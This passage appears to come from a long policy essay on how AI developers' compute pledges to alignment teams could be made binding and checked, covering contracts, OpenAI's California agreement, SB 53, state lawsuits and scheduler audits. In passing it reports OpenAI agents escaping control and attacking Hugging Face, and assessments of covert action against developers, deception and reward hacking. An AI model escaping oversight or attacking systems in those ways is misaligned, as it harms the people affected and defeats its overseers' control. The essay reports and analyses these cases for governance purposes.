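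A developer could also let the head of alignment exchange part of the compute for salaries. That would help a team short of people, but the team might struggle to get the chips back after hiring. A safer arrangement is to start with a smaller share and raise it automatically once the team has used, say, 80% of its allocation for two quarters in a row. The company would then not reserve thousands of chips for researchers it has not yet hired, and the team would not have to renegotiate each time it grew.

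## How a pledge can be made binding

A developer can agree to all of a safety team's terms and still ignore them if nobody can enforce them. The table lists eight ways of making a pledge, roughly from weakest to strongest, and shows how American law usually treats each one. The details vary by state and contract.

| Instrument | Who could enforce it | What they would have to prove | Likely remedy |
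|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Someone who relied on it, or a state | A clear promise and a resulting loss, or a misleading statement | Money, penalties or a court order |
| Written internal policy | Usually only management | That managers ignored the policy | A correction inside the company |
| Board resolution | The board, or sometimes stockholders | That directors breached their duties | A new decision, or damages |
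| Employment contract | The employee | A specific term and a breach | Money |
| Charter or public-benefit duty | Stockholders, or an attorney general if a nonprofit is involved | That directors disregarded the duty | A court order |
| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator | A breach of an agreed term | A court order |
| Statute | Usually an attorney general | A violation as the law defines it | Penalties, sometimes a court order |
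| Capacity held by a separate entity | The entity | That it owns or leases the capacity | The chips, or their market price |

Statutes come near the bottom of the table because a company cannot repeal them. But a statute with small fines may influence a company less than a good contract does.

### Promises inside the company

A researcher who turned down another job because of a public pledge could sue for the resulting loss, but would have to show that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable. OpenAI's 2023 announcement would be hard to sue over, because its wording leaves unclear how much compute it promised and to whom. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" resources in intervening when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That promise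 is even vaguer, and a breach of it would be very hard to prove.

A written internal policy can state what total the pledged share is calculated from, when the compute is due and who receives it. A research manager can cite the policy when a budget round goes badly, but the executives who wrote it can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

A board resolution prevents managers from changing the allocation on their own. The directors can still repeal it at a later meeting, and the researchers cannot sue to stop them. Anthropic explains in an account of its own governance that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Stockholders who want more revenue have little reason to sue when safety researchers don't get the compute they were promised.

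A board can make its resolution harder to reverse by involving an outsider. In September 2024, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee in a written consent. A year later, OpenAI agreed to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. A company could make a similar agreement about a compute minimum. Its board could still lower the minimum, but would have to notify an outsider first.

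If a compute pledge is written into a researcher's employment contract, the researcher can sue when the company breaks it. But courts usually award money instead of ordering the company to keep its promise, and the loss from an experiment that never ran is hard to value. The contract should therefore set the payment in advance. The company could, for example, agree to pay an outside alignment fund the market rental price of any GPU-hours it fails to deliver. A shortfall of 1,000 GPUs over one quarter would cost it about $4.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour and $13.1 million at $6, so the payment would rise with the company's incentive to use the GPUs elsewhere.

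A company could still gain by breaking the contract if it earns much more from a chip than the chip costs to rent. The researcher could ask for damages set at a multiple of the rental price, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like punishment instead of compensation. The researcher also has to be willing to sue a current or former employer.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to making money. In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into one controlled by its nonprofit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, on terms set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

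OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under the agreement, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only this mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. If dividing compute between alignment research and products is a safety issue, the directors could not refuse researchers compute simply because the chips would earn more if used for products. But OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The directors could also decide that faster product growth serves the mission, so the rule does not guarantee the researchers any compute.

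The agreement also requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs to support the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The agreement does not mention compute, but its list of resources includes AI models and research and is explicitly not exhaustive, so the nonprofit could make a good case for asking for compute.

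On paper, this is a stronger right than the Superalignment team had. However, it belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company's alignment researchers, so the nonprofit would need research of its own to support. The nonprofit's board may also be reluctant to make a request, because most of its members would also receive it as directors of the company. In September 2026, every member except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

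The nonprofit uses some of its powers. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance. But the committee has an explicit right to approve or stop releases, while to request compute it would have to rely on the general clause about resources.

If OpenAI broke the agreement, the attorney general could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. He would have to prove that OpenAI breached a particular term, and he would probably ask for a court order, since the agreement sets no penalties. Neither side can end the agreement alone, which makes it much more durable than a company policy. But the agreement states that it contains all the terms the parties agreed on, so the 20% pledge is not part of it.

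Researchers and the public are not parties to the agreement and can only lobby the officials who are. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta in May 2026 to reopen the deal. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, negotiated similar terms, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

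A regulator has the most bargaining power before it approves a transaction, so that is the best time to propose exact wording for a compute minimum in such an agreement. After approval, one remaining opportunity is the report on its mission that the company must publish at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to give specific figures for the resources that the Safety and Security Committee receives, and OpenAI could report alignment compute in the same way.

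### False statements under SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires every large AI developer, not only one that needs approval for a deal, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. One listed cause is a model evading its developer's control, a central concern of alignment research.

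The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. A company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

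A developer that put a compute minimum in its framework would therefore break the law by missing it. If the developer made the promise elsewhere, the attorney general would have to prove that it had said something materially false. That would be hard to prove about the original promise, because the company may have meant it at the time. A later statement that alignment research gets 10% of compute would be much easier to challenge if the company's records showed 2%. But lawmakers exempted statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A company that defined safety work loosely could use that exemption to defend a high figure.

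According to the same analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the earlier example, setting aside 10,000 chips cost a company $175 million a year at a margin of $2 per chip per hour. If each missed quarter counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $4 million a year, which is the margin on about 230 chips. Even the original maximum would have brought the total to only $40 million. Unless a court counts violations far more often than once a quarter, the law is more useful for the investigation and publicity that a violation could bring than for its penalties.

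Penalties for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to put less in it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. A company could likewise advertise a compute pledge on its website and leave it out of the document that carries penalties. A law that required every framework to state how much compute alignment research receives would prevent that omission.

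### Consumer-protection suits

States can also use older laws against misleading business practices. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

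The introduction to the complaint focuses on what OpenAI said about its safeguards and monitoring, which the state can compare with what happened in July. It does not mention the 20% pledge. The state could take the same approach to a compute pledge if the company had made a specific claim about how much compute it had delivered, such as a percentage for last year.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for breach of the 2025 agreement. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. More importantly, the state wants OpenAI to give up profits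 from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to the company's practices.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned model activity, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to stronger safeguards and to technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

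Florida cited the pledge when it sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman promised the team 20% of OpenAI's computing power and that OpenAI provided only 1% to 2%. It dates the promise to 2022 instead of 2023 and leaves out the words "secured to date". Its source is the New Yorker article, so it adds no new evidence about the shortfall. Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit.

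Florida's case includes the pledge as background but not in its list of deceptive statements, which covers claims about the safety, abilities and testing of ChatGPT. This choice makes sense because Florida has to show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. A state would struggle to show that people chose ChatGPT because of a promise about research on superintelligence. Researchers were the people most likely to have relied on the promise, and they were not acting as consumers. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per wilful violation, but that money would not go to alignment research.

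Eight more states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety in October 2026, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. A state that settles could ask for a minimum amount of compute for safety research as one of the terms. The pledge would then be an agreement with a regulator, which the state could enforce without proving that anyone had been misled.

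### What a stock market listing adds

Investors can also sue a listed company for making false statements. Under American securities law, investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, that the statement mattered to investors, and that they lost money because of it. If the statement is in a document the company used to sell shares to the public, buyers usually do not have to prove intent. Anthropic, which has filed for a listing, would therefore take a greater risk by putting a false compute figure in its prospectus than in a blog post.

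Investors would have difficulty proving a loss. A developer that moves chips from alignment research to paying customers may earn more, and its shares may rise. Investors would probably have a claim only if the shares fell after the truth came out, and any compensation would go to them, not the researchers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, can act without showing that an investor lost money, but it too enforces honest disclosure, not the delivery of compute. A company can also avoid the legal risk by publishing no figure. A stock market listing is therefore most useful when a pledge already requires the company to report a number every quarter.

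### Compute in separate hands

All of these instruments leave the chips with the developer, so someone else has to enforce the pledge if the developer stops delivering. If a separate entity owns the chips or holds the lease on them, the developer can't withdraw them without first getting them back. This is the strongest form of ring-fencing, and it would also make the damages from a breach easy to calculate, because chips have a market rent.

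Anthropic's October 2026 share pledge is a partial model for a binding compute pledge. Only the first 5% is fixed, once shareholders approve it, and the board can decide whether to add more later. The National reported that Anthropic would wholly own the company that holds the shares. An owner normally controls such a company unless its governing documents say otherwise. A similar entity for compute would need independent directors, a purpose limited to alignment research, and a rule against returning assets to the developer.

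Compute is harder to hand over than shares because chips need electricity, maintenance and eventually replacement after the transfer. A developer could give the entity chips outright, but they would become a smaller part of the developer's total compute as it bought newer ones. It could instead prepay a cloud provider for capacity in the entity's name. Renting 10,000 H100s for three years at $2 an hour each would cost about $526 million. Once the developer had paid, its managers could not take the capacity back if chip prices rose, though the contract should also stop the entity from reselling it for profit.

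Giving the entity shares to spend on compute would let its budget grow with the developer. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a stake in the company, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. If the nonprofit could sell 1% of its stake at that value, the proceeds would rent about 114,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. That is almost 7% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the stake doubled in value while rents rose by 60%, the same 1% would rent about 143,000. Shares therefore offer some protection against rising chip prices, but they would buy far less in a market crash.

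The main weakness of a separate entity is that it may lack access to models. Researchers with their own chips still cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer lets them, and copying it to another data centre would give thieves a second target. It would be better for the entity to lease chips inside the developer's secure facilities. The developer would run the machines but have no right to reassign them, and a separate contract would guarantee access to current models. The developer could still obstruct the work, for instance by delaying access, so the contract should treat any loss of access in the same way as a loss of compute.

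### When to release the company

The harder a promise is to escape, the more it burdens the company if circumstances change. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute promises five to alignment research, then loses revenue and has to give up 30 units. A running share of 5% would fall to 3.5 units without any change to the terms. A fixed promise of five units would rise to about 7% of the remaining compute, and the company could not reduce prepaid capacity at all. Fixed amounts and prepaid leases therefore need a release clause more than running shares do.

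An emergency is a weaker reason to release a company from its pledge. If a company has reserved 5% of its chips for alignment research and suddenly needs more to monitor dangerous models, it can take them from the other 95%.

Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the company needs the nonprofit's permission to end its duty to provide resources. This is a strong protection if the nonprofit is independent, but having the same directors on both boards weakens it. A release clause should therefore depend on facts that someone outside management can confirm, rather than on consent alone. The following clause would supplement the earlier model clause by allowing a temporary reduction without the consent of the head of alignment research.

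> (1) The Company may reduce the minimum by up to half if its revenue for two consecutive quarters is at least one-third lower than a year earlier, but it must then reduce compute for capability research by at least the same proportion. (2) If the alignment team has used less than half of its allocation for four consecutive quarters, despite having the hardware and model access the Company promised, the Company may reduce the minimum to 125% of the team's average use. (3) If a court or regulator orders the Company to stop the work, the minimum does not apply to that work while the order lasts. (4) Higher compute prices, customer demand and competitors' conduct are not grounds for a reduction. (5) A director independent of management must confirm the grounds in writing before any reduction under (1) or (2), and the Company must publish the confirmation within 30 days. (6) A reduction ends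 after two quarters unless the director confirms the grounds again.

The requirement to cut capability research in the same proportion is the clause's most important protection. A company in real financial trouble will be making those cuts anyway, but the requirement discourages a company that wants only the safety team's chips from taking them.

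## How to check whether the compute was delivered

A promised minimum protects researchers only if someone can measure how much compute they received. Large developers already have most of the data for this, because their engineers need it to run the machines.

### What scheduling records contain

Researchers on a large cluster usually submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues them, assigns them to chips as chips become free, and keeps a record of each one. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, records each job's owner and project account, the number and type of chips, the job's priority, and when it was queued, started and ended. It also records how the job ended, for example whether it succeeded, crashed, hit a hardware fault or was interrupted by a more urgent job. A developer's own system may differ in detail, but it needs much the same information to allocate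 chips.

Multiplying a job's chips by its running time gives its chip-hours, and subtracting the time it joined the queue from the time it started gives the wait. A checker can turn these entries into a delivered share in six steps:

1. List every chip the company operated or rented during the quarter, by type, and compare the list with supplier invoices and electricity use.
2. Export the jobs of the whole company, and confirm that running, idle and broken hours add up to the chips on the list.
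3. Select the jobs in the alignment team's accounts, and read a random sample to see whether they meet the pledge's definition.
4. Remove the hours that the team could not use, and add idle hours that it could have used.
5. Convert the team's hours and the company's capacity into H100-equivalents.
6. Divide the first by the second.

The first step matters because a research scheduler may not cover the machines that serve customers, which belong in the total.

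Under the model clause, the developer promises to make compute available, whether or not the team uses it. An idle hour should therefore count as delivered if the chips were free and the team had no jobs waiting, but not if the team had jobs in the queue that the scheduler did not run. Hardware faults affect every team, so the checker should deduct the hours lost to them from both the numerator and the denominator, or from neither.

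### How 10% of the chips becomes 3.4% of the capacity

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, of which 9,000 are H100s and 1,000 are A100s, the previous generation. It gives all the A100s to its alignment team and reports that the team has 10% of its chips. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and the fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion. The team's share of capacity is therefore:

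(1,000 × 312) ÷ (1,000 × 312 + 9,000 × 989) = 3.4%

The result depends on which specification limits the work, as the same 1,000 chips show on five measures.

| Measure | A100 (80 GB version) | H100 | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 10% |
| Speed of reading memory | 2.0 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second | about 6% |
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 3.4% |
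| 8-bit operations per second, for training | none, so 312 trillion at 16 bits | 1,979 trillion | 1.7% |

A team that mostly runs evaluations loses less from old chips than a team that trains models, because the speed of reading memory often limits how fast a model generates text. A training test that takes 42 hours on 64 H100s would take about 133 hours on 64 A100s at the same utilisation.

Memory can also rule out an experiment. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 GB at 16 bits. It fits in a server with eight 80 GB chips, but not in one with eight of the older 40 GB A100s. The model can be split across servers, but then the network between them can slow the work more than the chips do. A pledge can use 16-bit operations as its standard unit, as H100-equivalents usually do, but the checker should also report memory and the largest group of chips the team could use together.

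### How a delivered share can mislead

Scheduling records can be accurate and still overstate what researchers got. In the example, the team's 1,000 A100s could provide 2.19 million chip-hours in a quarter. The checker finds that other teams held the chips for 100,000 of those hours while alignment jobs waited. Another 90,000 hours were idle with an empty queue, so they count as delivered. The remaining 2 million hours went to jobs in the alignment accounts. Of these, 300,000 went to training a misuse classifier that a manager had moved into those accounts, and interruptions wasted another 200,000.

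| Running total | A100-hours | Share of company capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All hours, adjusted for chip speed | 2,190,000 | 3.4% |
| Without hours that other teams held | 2,090,000 | 3.2% |
| Without the relabelled classifier work | 1,790,000 | 2.8% |
| Without work lost to interruptions | 1,590,000 | 2.5% |

The company's 10% has become 2.5%, and about nine-tenths of the difference comes from the age of the chips. Old chips were also a complaint about the compute given to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose small share was reportedly on the company's oldest cluster.

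Relabelling is the hardest of these problems to find, because the scheduler stores only the account that someone chose for a job. The checker has to read the experiment's description or code, or ask the researcher who ran it. If the checker samples jobs, each job's chance of selection should be proportional to its chip-hours, because a few large jobs can use most of the total. If 15 of 100 jobs sampled this way turn out not to be safety research, the true share of mislabelled hours is probably between 8% and 22%. A sample of 400 would halve that margin.

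The lost work and delays caused by low priority are easier to see. When an urgent job displaces another, the displaced job normally restarts from its last saved copy and loses the work done since then. The scheduler records the interruption, but the checker needs the job's own logs to see how much work was repeated. Long waits do not reduce chip-hours, so the checker should compare the team's waiting times with those of capability researchers for jobs of similar size.

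### Who could do the checking

The alignment team can start checking without anyone's permission, because it knows which requests managers refused, how long its jobs waited and which chips it used. To calculate its share of the company's compute, it also needs the company's total capacity, which managers may not disclose. A team that wants more chips has an interest in reporting a shortfall, so it should keep records that someone else can verify.

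Directors can demand any record, but few have the time or expertise to examine millions of computing jobs, and they usually work from management's summaries. A board could ask the safety team and the finance department for separate accounts of the compute delivered, and have someone explain any difference.

An outside accountant is well suited to doing the count. Accountants already carry out lists of agreed checks for clients and report what they found, without giving an overall opinion. The six steps above could serve as that list, and an alignment researcher from outside the company could judge the sampled jobs. Both could work on the developer's premises and publish only the results. The independent director who confirms reductions under the release clause should choose both the accountant and the researcher, because managers who missed the target would have a reason to pick lenient ones.

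### What OpenAI's embedded assessors will examine

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal systems and staff, might be well placed to check a compute pledge. In September 2026 Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed in October that outside evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Employees who run experiments can normally see at least part of the queue of computing jobs, so that access might have been enough to start checking whether the compute was delivered.

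On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of each assessment.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Mention of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI provides compute for tests |
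| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | None |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | OpenAI provides compute for tests |

Compute allocation is outside the scope of all four assessments. OpenAI will lend chips to Apollo and Transluce for their work, but it has not asked anyone to find out how many chips its own alignment researchers get. METR's records might let it estimate the size of one training run, but not the share of compute that goes to safety. More broadly, thezvi notes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

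An assessor could still hear about a shortage by accident, but would have trouble reporting it. Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees they may consult. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an alignment researcher complained that her jobs had waited for weeks, Apollo would need the scheduling records or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. But it could say publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

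Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. Staff messages would be an obvious place to look for refused requests for compute, which may never reach the scheduler because staff don't submit jobs they have no chips to run.

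Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the assessment's scope within weeks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if the two sides can disagree about access to evidence on the assessment's main subject, an assessor should not expect to get scheduling records that the agreement does not name.

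OpenAI may widen the scope later. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce plans a second assessment in early 2027, which will cover how evaluation results inform decisions to release models. A future agreement could add the quarter's job records, with project names replaced by codes, and the right to look up the projects behind a random sample of those jobs.

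### What the White House accord's auditors will examine

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). These controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from gaining access to systems in unintended ways.

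The quoted commitments do not mention compute or research budgets, so a company could meet all of them while giving no compute to researchers studying future models. An auditor who found that a company's monitoring failed for lack of chips could reasonably report the shortage, but would have no similar reason to ask whether those researchers had enough.

The accord is voluntary and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories have agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. This gives advocates of compute reporting an opening, but they would need to persuade the companies to include an adequately resourced safety team among the controls that auditors examine. Each company must also designate an independent board committee to receive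 the auditors' reports, and that committee could request a compute count without waiting for an industry standard.

### What outsiders can infer

People without access to any of these records have tried to infer a company's priorities from its publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share had changed up to 2025.

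OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell. Finke called Anthropic's decline very robust and the biggest surprise in the data, but suggested that its capabilities staff might just have become more vocal. The comparison between companies is weaker because the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and because a blog post counts as much as a research paper. A commenter on the forum version of Finke's study pointed out that it had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog and so undercounted the company's safety work.

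Another commenter's more basic objection was that the companies publish little of their work on frontier models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which makes safety look like a smaller share of its research. Finke replied that successful results should become public after about six months. The commenter answered that companies rarely share research that improves their best models, although many publish commercially useful safety work.

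That secrecy could severely distort the figures. Suppose a company runs 200 projects, of which 20 concern safety, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 15 of the others. Safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. Even a complete list of projects would be a poor guide to compute, because an experiment that trains a model from scratch can use 10,000 times as much compute as a short one. A change in safety's share of publications is a reason to ask a company questions, but nobody can calculate safety's share of compute from it.

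A safety team's headcount is more useful for spotting an implausible compute claim than for estimating how much compute the team received. By Epoch AI's estimate, 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be 87,000 H100-equivalents. In a team of 25, each person would have nearly 3,500, enough to run about 25 projects of the size costed earlier at the same time. A company that reported such figures would either have AI agents running most of the experiments or be counting other work as safety research. A plausible ratio of chips to staff would not prove that the team had received the chips.

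Statements from staff have been the best outside evidence, though they come late and the company may contradict them, as happened with OpenAI's pledge. They are most useful when they give a percentage, its base, the dates and the type of chip. Former staff may now speak more freely because OpenAI has removed the silence clauses from its exit terms, according to a 2024 post by Altman that The Decoder reported. But in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outside evaluators, according to thezvi. He thinks the dismissals may discourage others from talking to assessors.

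### Five figures to publish each quarter

A developer could replace most of this guesswork with five figures. The example column uses the company described above, with an invented waiting time.

| Figure | Example | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research's share of company capacity, in H100-equivalents | 2.5% | A missed minimum |
| Newest chips as a share of the team's chips, and of the company's | 0% and 90% | Old hardware |
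| Hours reclassified as alignment research, as a share of the team's recorded hours | 15% | Relabelling |
| Recorded hours lost to interruptions | 10% | Low priority |
| Median wait, relative to capability research jobs of similar size | 4 times as long | Chips that are hard to use |

The company should publish its definition of alignment research and its conversion rates once, then report any changes. It should also say whether an outside accountant checked the figures and, if so, whether the accountant found any misclassified work.

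Competitors would learn little from these numbers. They include no project names, chip totals or spending, and because the first figure is a share of all capacity, it would not jump when the company started a large training run. Competitors might be able to infer a rush before a product launch from the waiting times, so the company could publish everything one quarter late and round the shares to the nearest half percentage point. Anthropic has already published a safety share for a single week, and OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, from which rivals can learn more about its growth than they would from any figure in the table.

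## What follows when alignment research depends on developers' hardware

Even with accurate figures on how much compute alignment research gets, outsiders would still have to decide how much is enough. That is becoming harder to judge because AI systems now do some of the research, on the same chips that developers use for everything else.

### The case for one-third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known proposal. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, three days after Leike's posts about his team's lack of compute.

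They mainly argue that safety research is neglected. By the estimates they cite, only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. They also argue that companies can get more capable models by training bigger ones, but that this will not solve the safety problems, which need dedicated research and perhaps breakthroughs. They think preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

These reasons support spending much more, but they do not justify one-third specifically. Bengio and colleagues describe that share as comparable to spending on capabilities, so it reflects a priority rather than an estimate of how much researchers could use. The 1% to 3% figure is also a share of papers across the field, which is weak evidence of how developers divide their budgets.

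Safety research accounted for 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. Raising that share to a third would increase its weekly safety compute from roughly $30 million to $170 million, on the earlier estimate of its spending. But the proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, and its list of research areas includes bias and defences against misuse, so alignment researchers might get only a small part of the third.

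*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a legal minimum for safety research of 5% of each frontier company's total compute, rising to perhaps 25%. The equivalent share of R&D compute would be higher. If R&D takes two-thirds of the total, as at Anthropic, 25% of total compute equals 37.5% of R&D compute.

One objection to any such share is that it measures effort, not results. Gan's economic model shows how much this could matter. In the table, a developer raises safety research from 5% to 14.5% of its compute, taking the extra compute from customers. The rows differ only in how productive safety research is assumed to be.

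| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe at 5% | Risk at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Half the baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

The same increase in compute cuts the risk by about 17 percentage points at baseline productivity, but by only about one point at a quarter of that productivity. These probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts, but the comparison is a good reason to ask a safety team what it learned in addition to how much compute it used.

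Another objection is that much safety work also improves products. Bengio and colleagues' list of areas includes honest output and reliable behaviour in new situations, which customers want too. A developer could therefore reach a target partly by relabelling work it had already planned. Safety work could also speed up the capabilities that make safety research urgent. Gan tested a case in which each unit of safety compute did a fifth as much for capabilities as a unit spent on them directly. The risk at a 14.5% share rose by less than one point, so in this model a moderate benefit to capabilities raises risk far less than unproductive research does.

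AI Futures Project would discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety research by requiring them to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The group acknowledges that companies might keep their latest code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their best models. It would therefore start at 5%, a share low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities.

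### When compute also supplies the researchers

The strongest argument against giving safety research a large share of compute has been that safety teams lack people more than chips. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. They built AI agents to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The think tank IFP puts the agents' improvement at 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

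If agents like these can do a researcher's job, a safety team can use compute to run both its experiments and the agents that conduct them. A team of 25 could then use far more chips than its members could keep busy on their own, so a promised share of compute would be worth more to it.

The same is true of capability teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this speeds up its work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI systems can help alignment researchers in the same way. So far, AI systems mostly help with other work. In the July week, 12% of the compute for research that they carried out themselves went to safety.

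### Anthropic's August 2026 study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most detailed test of automated alignment research so far, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

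For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the code trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

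They were trying to raise this score on three to five safety tests:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

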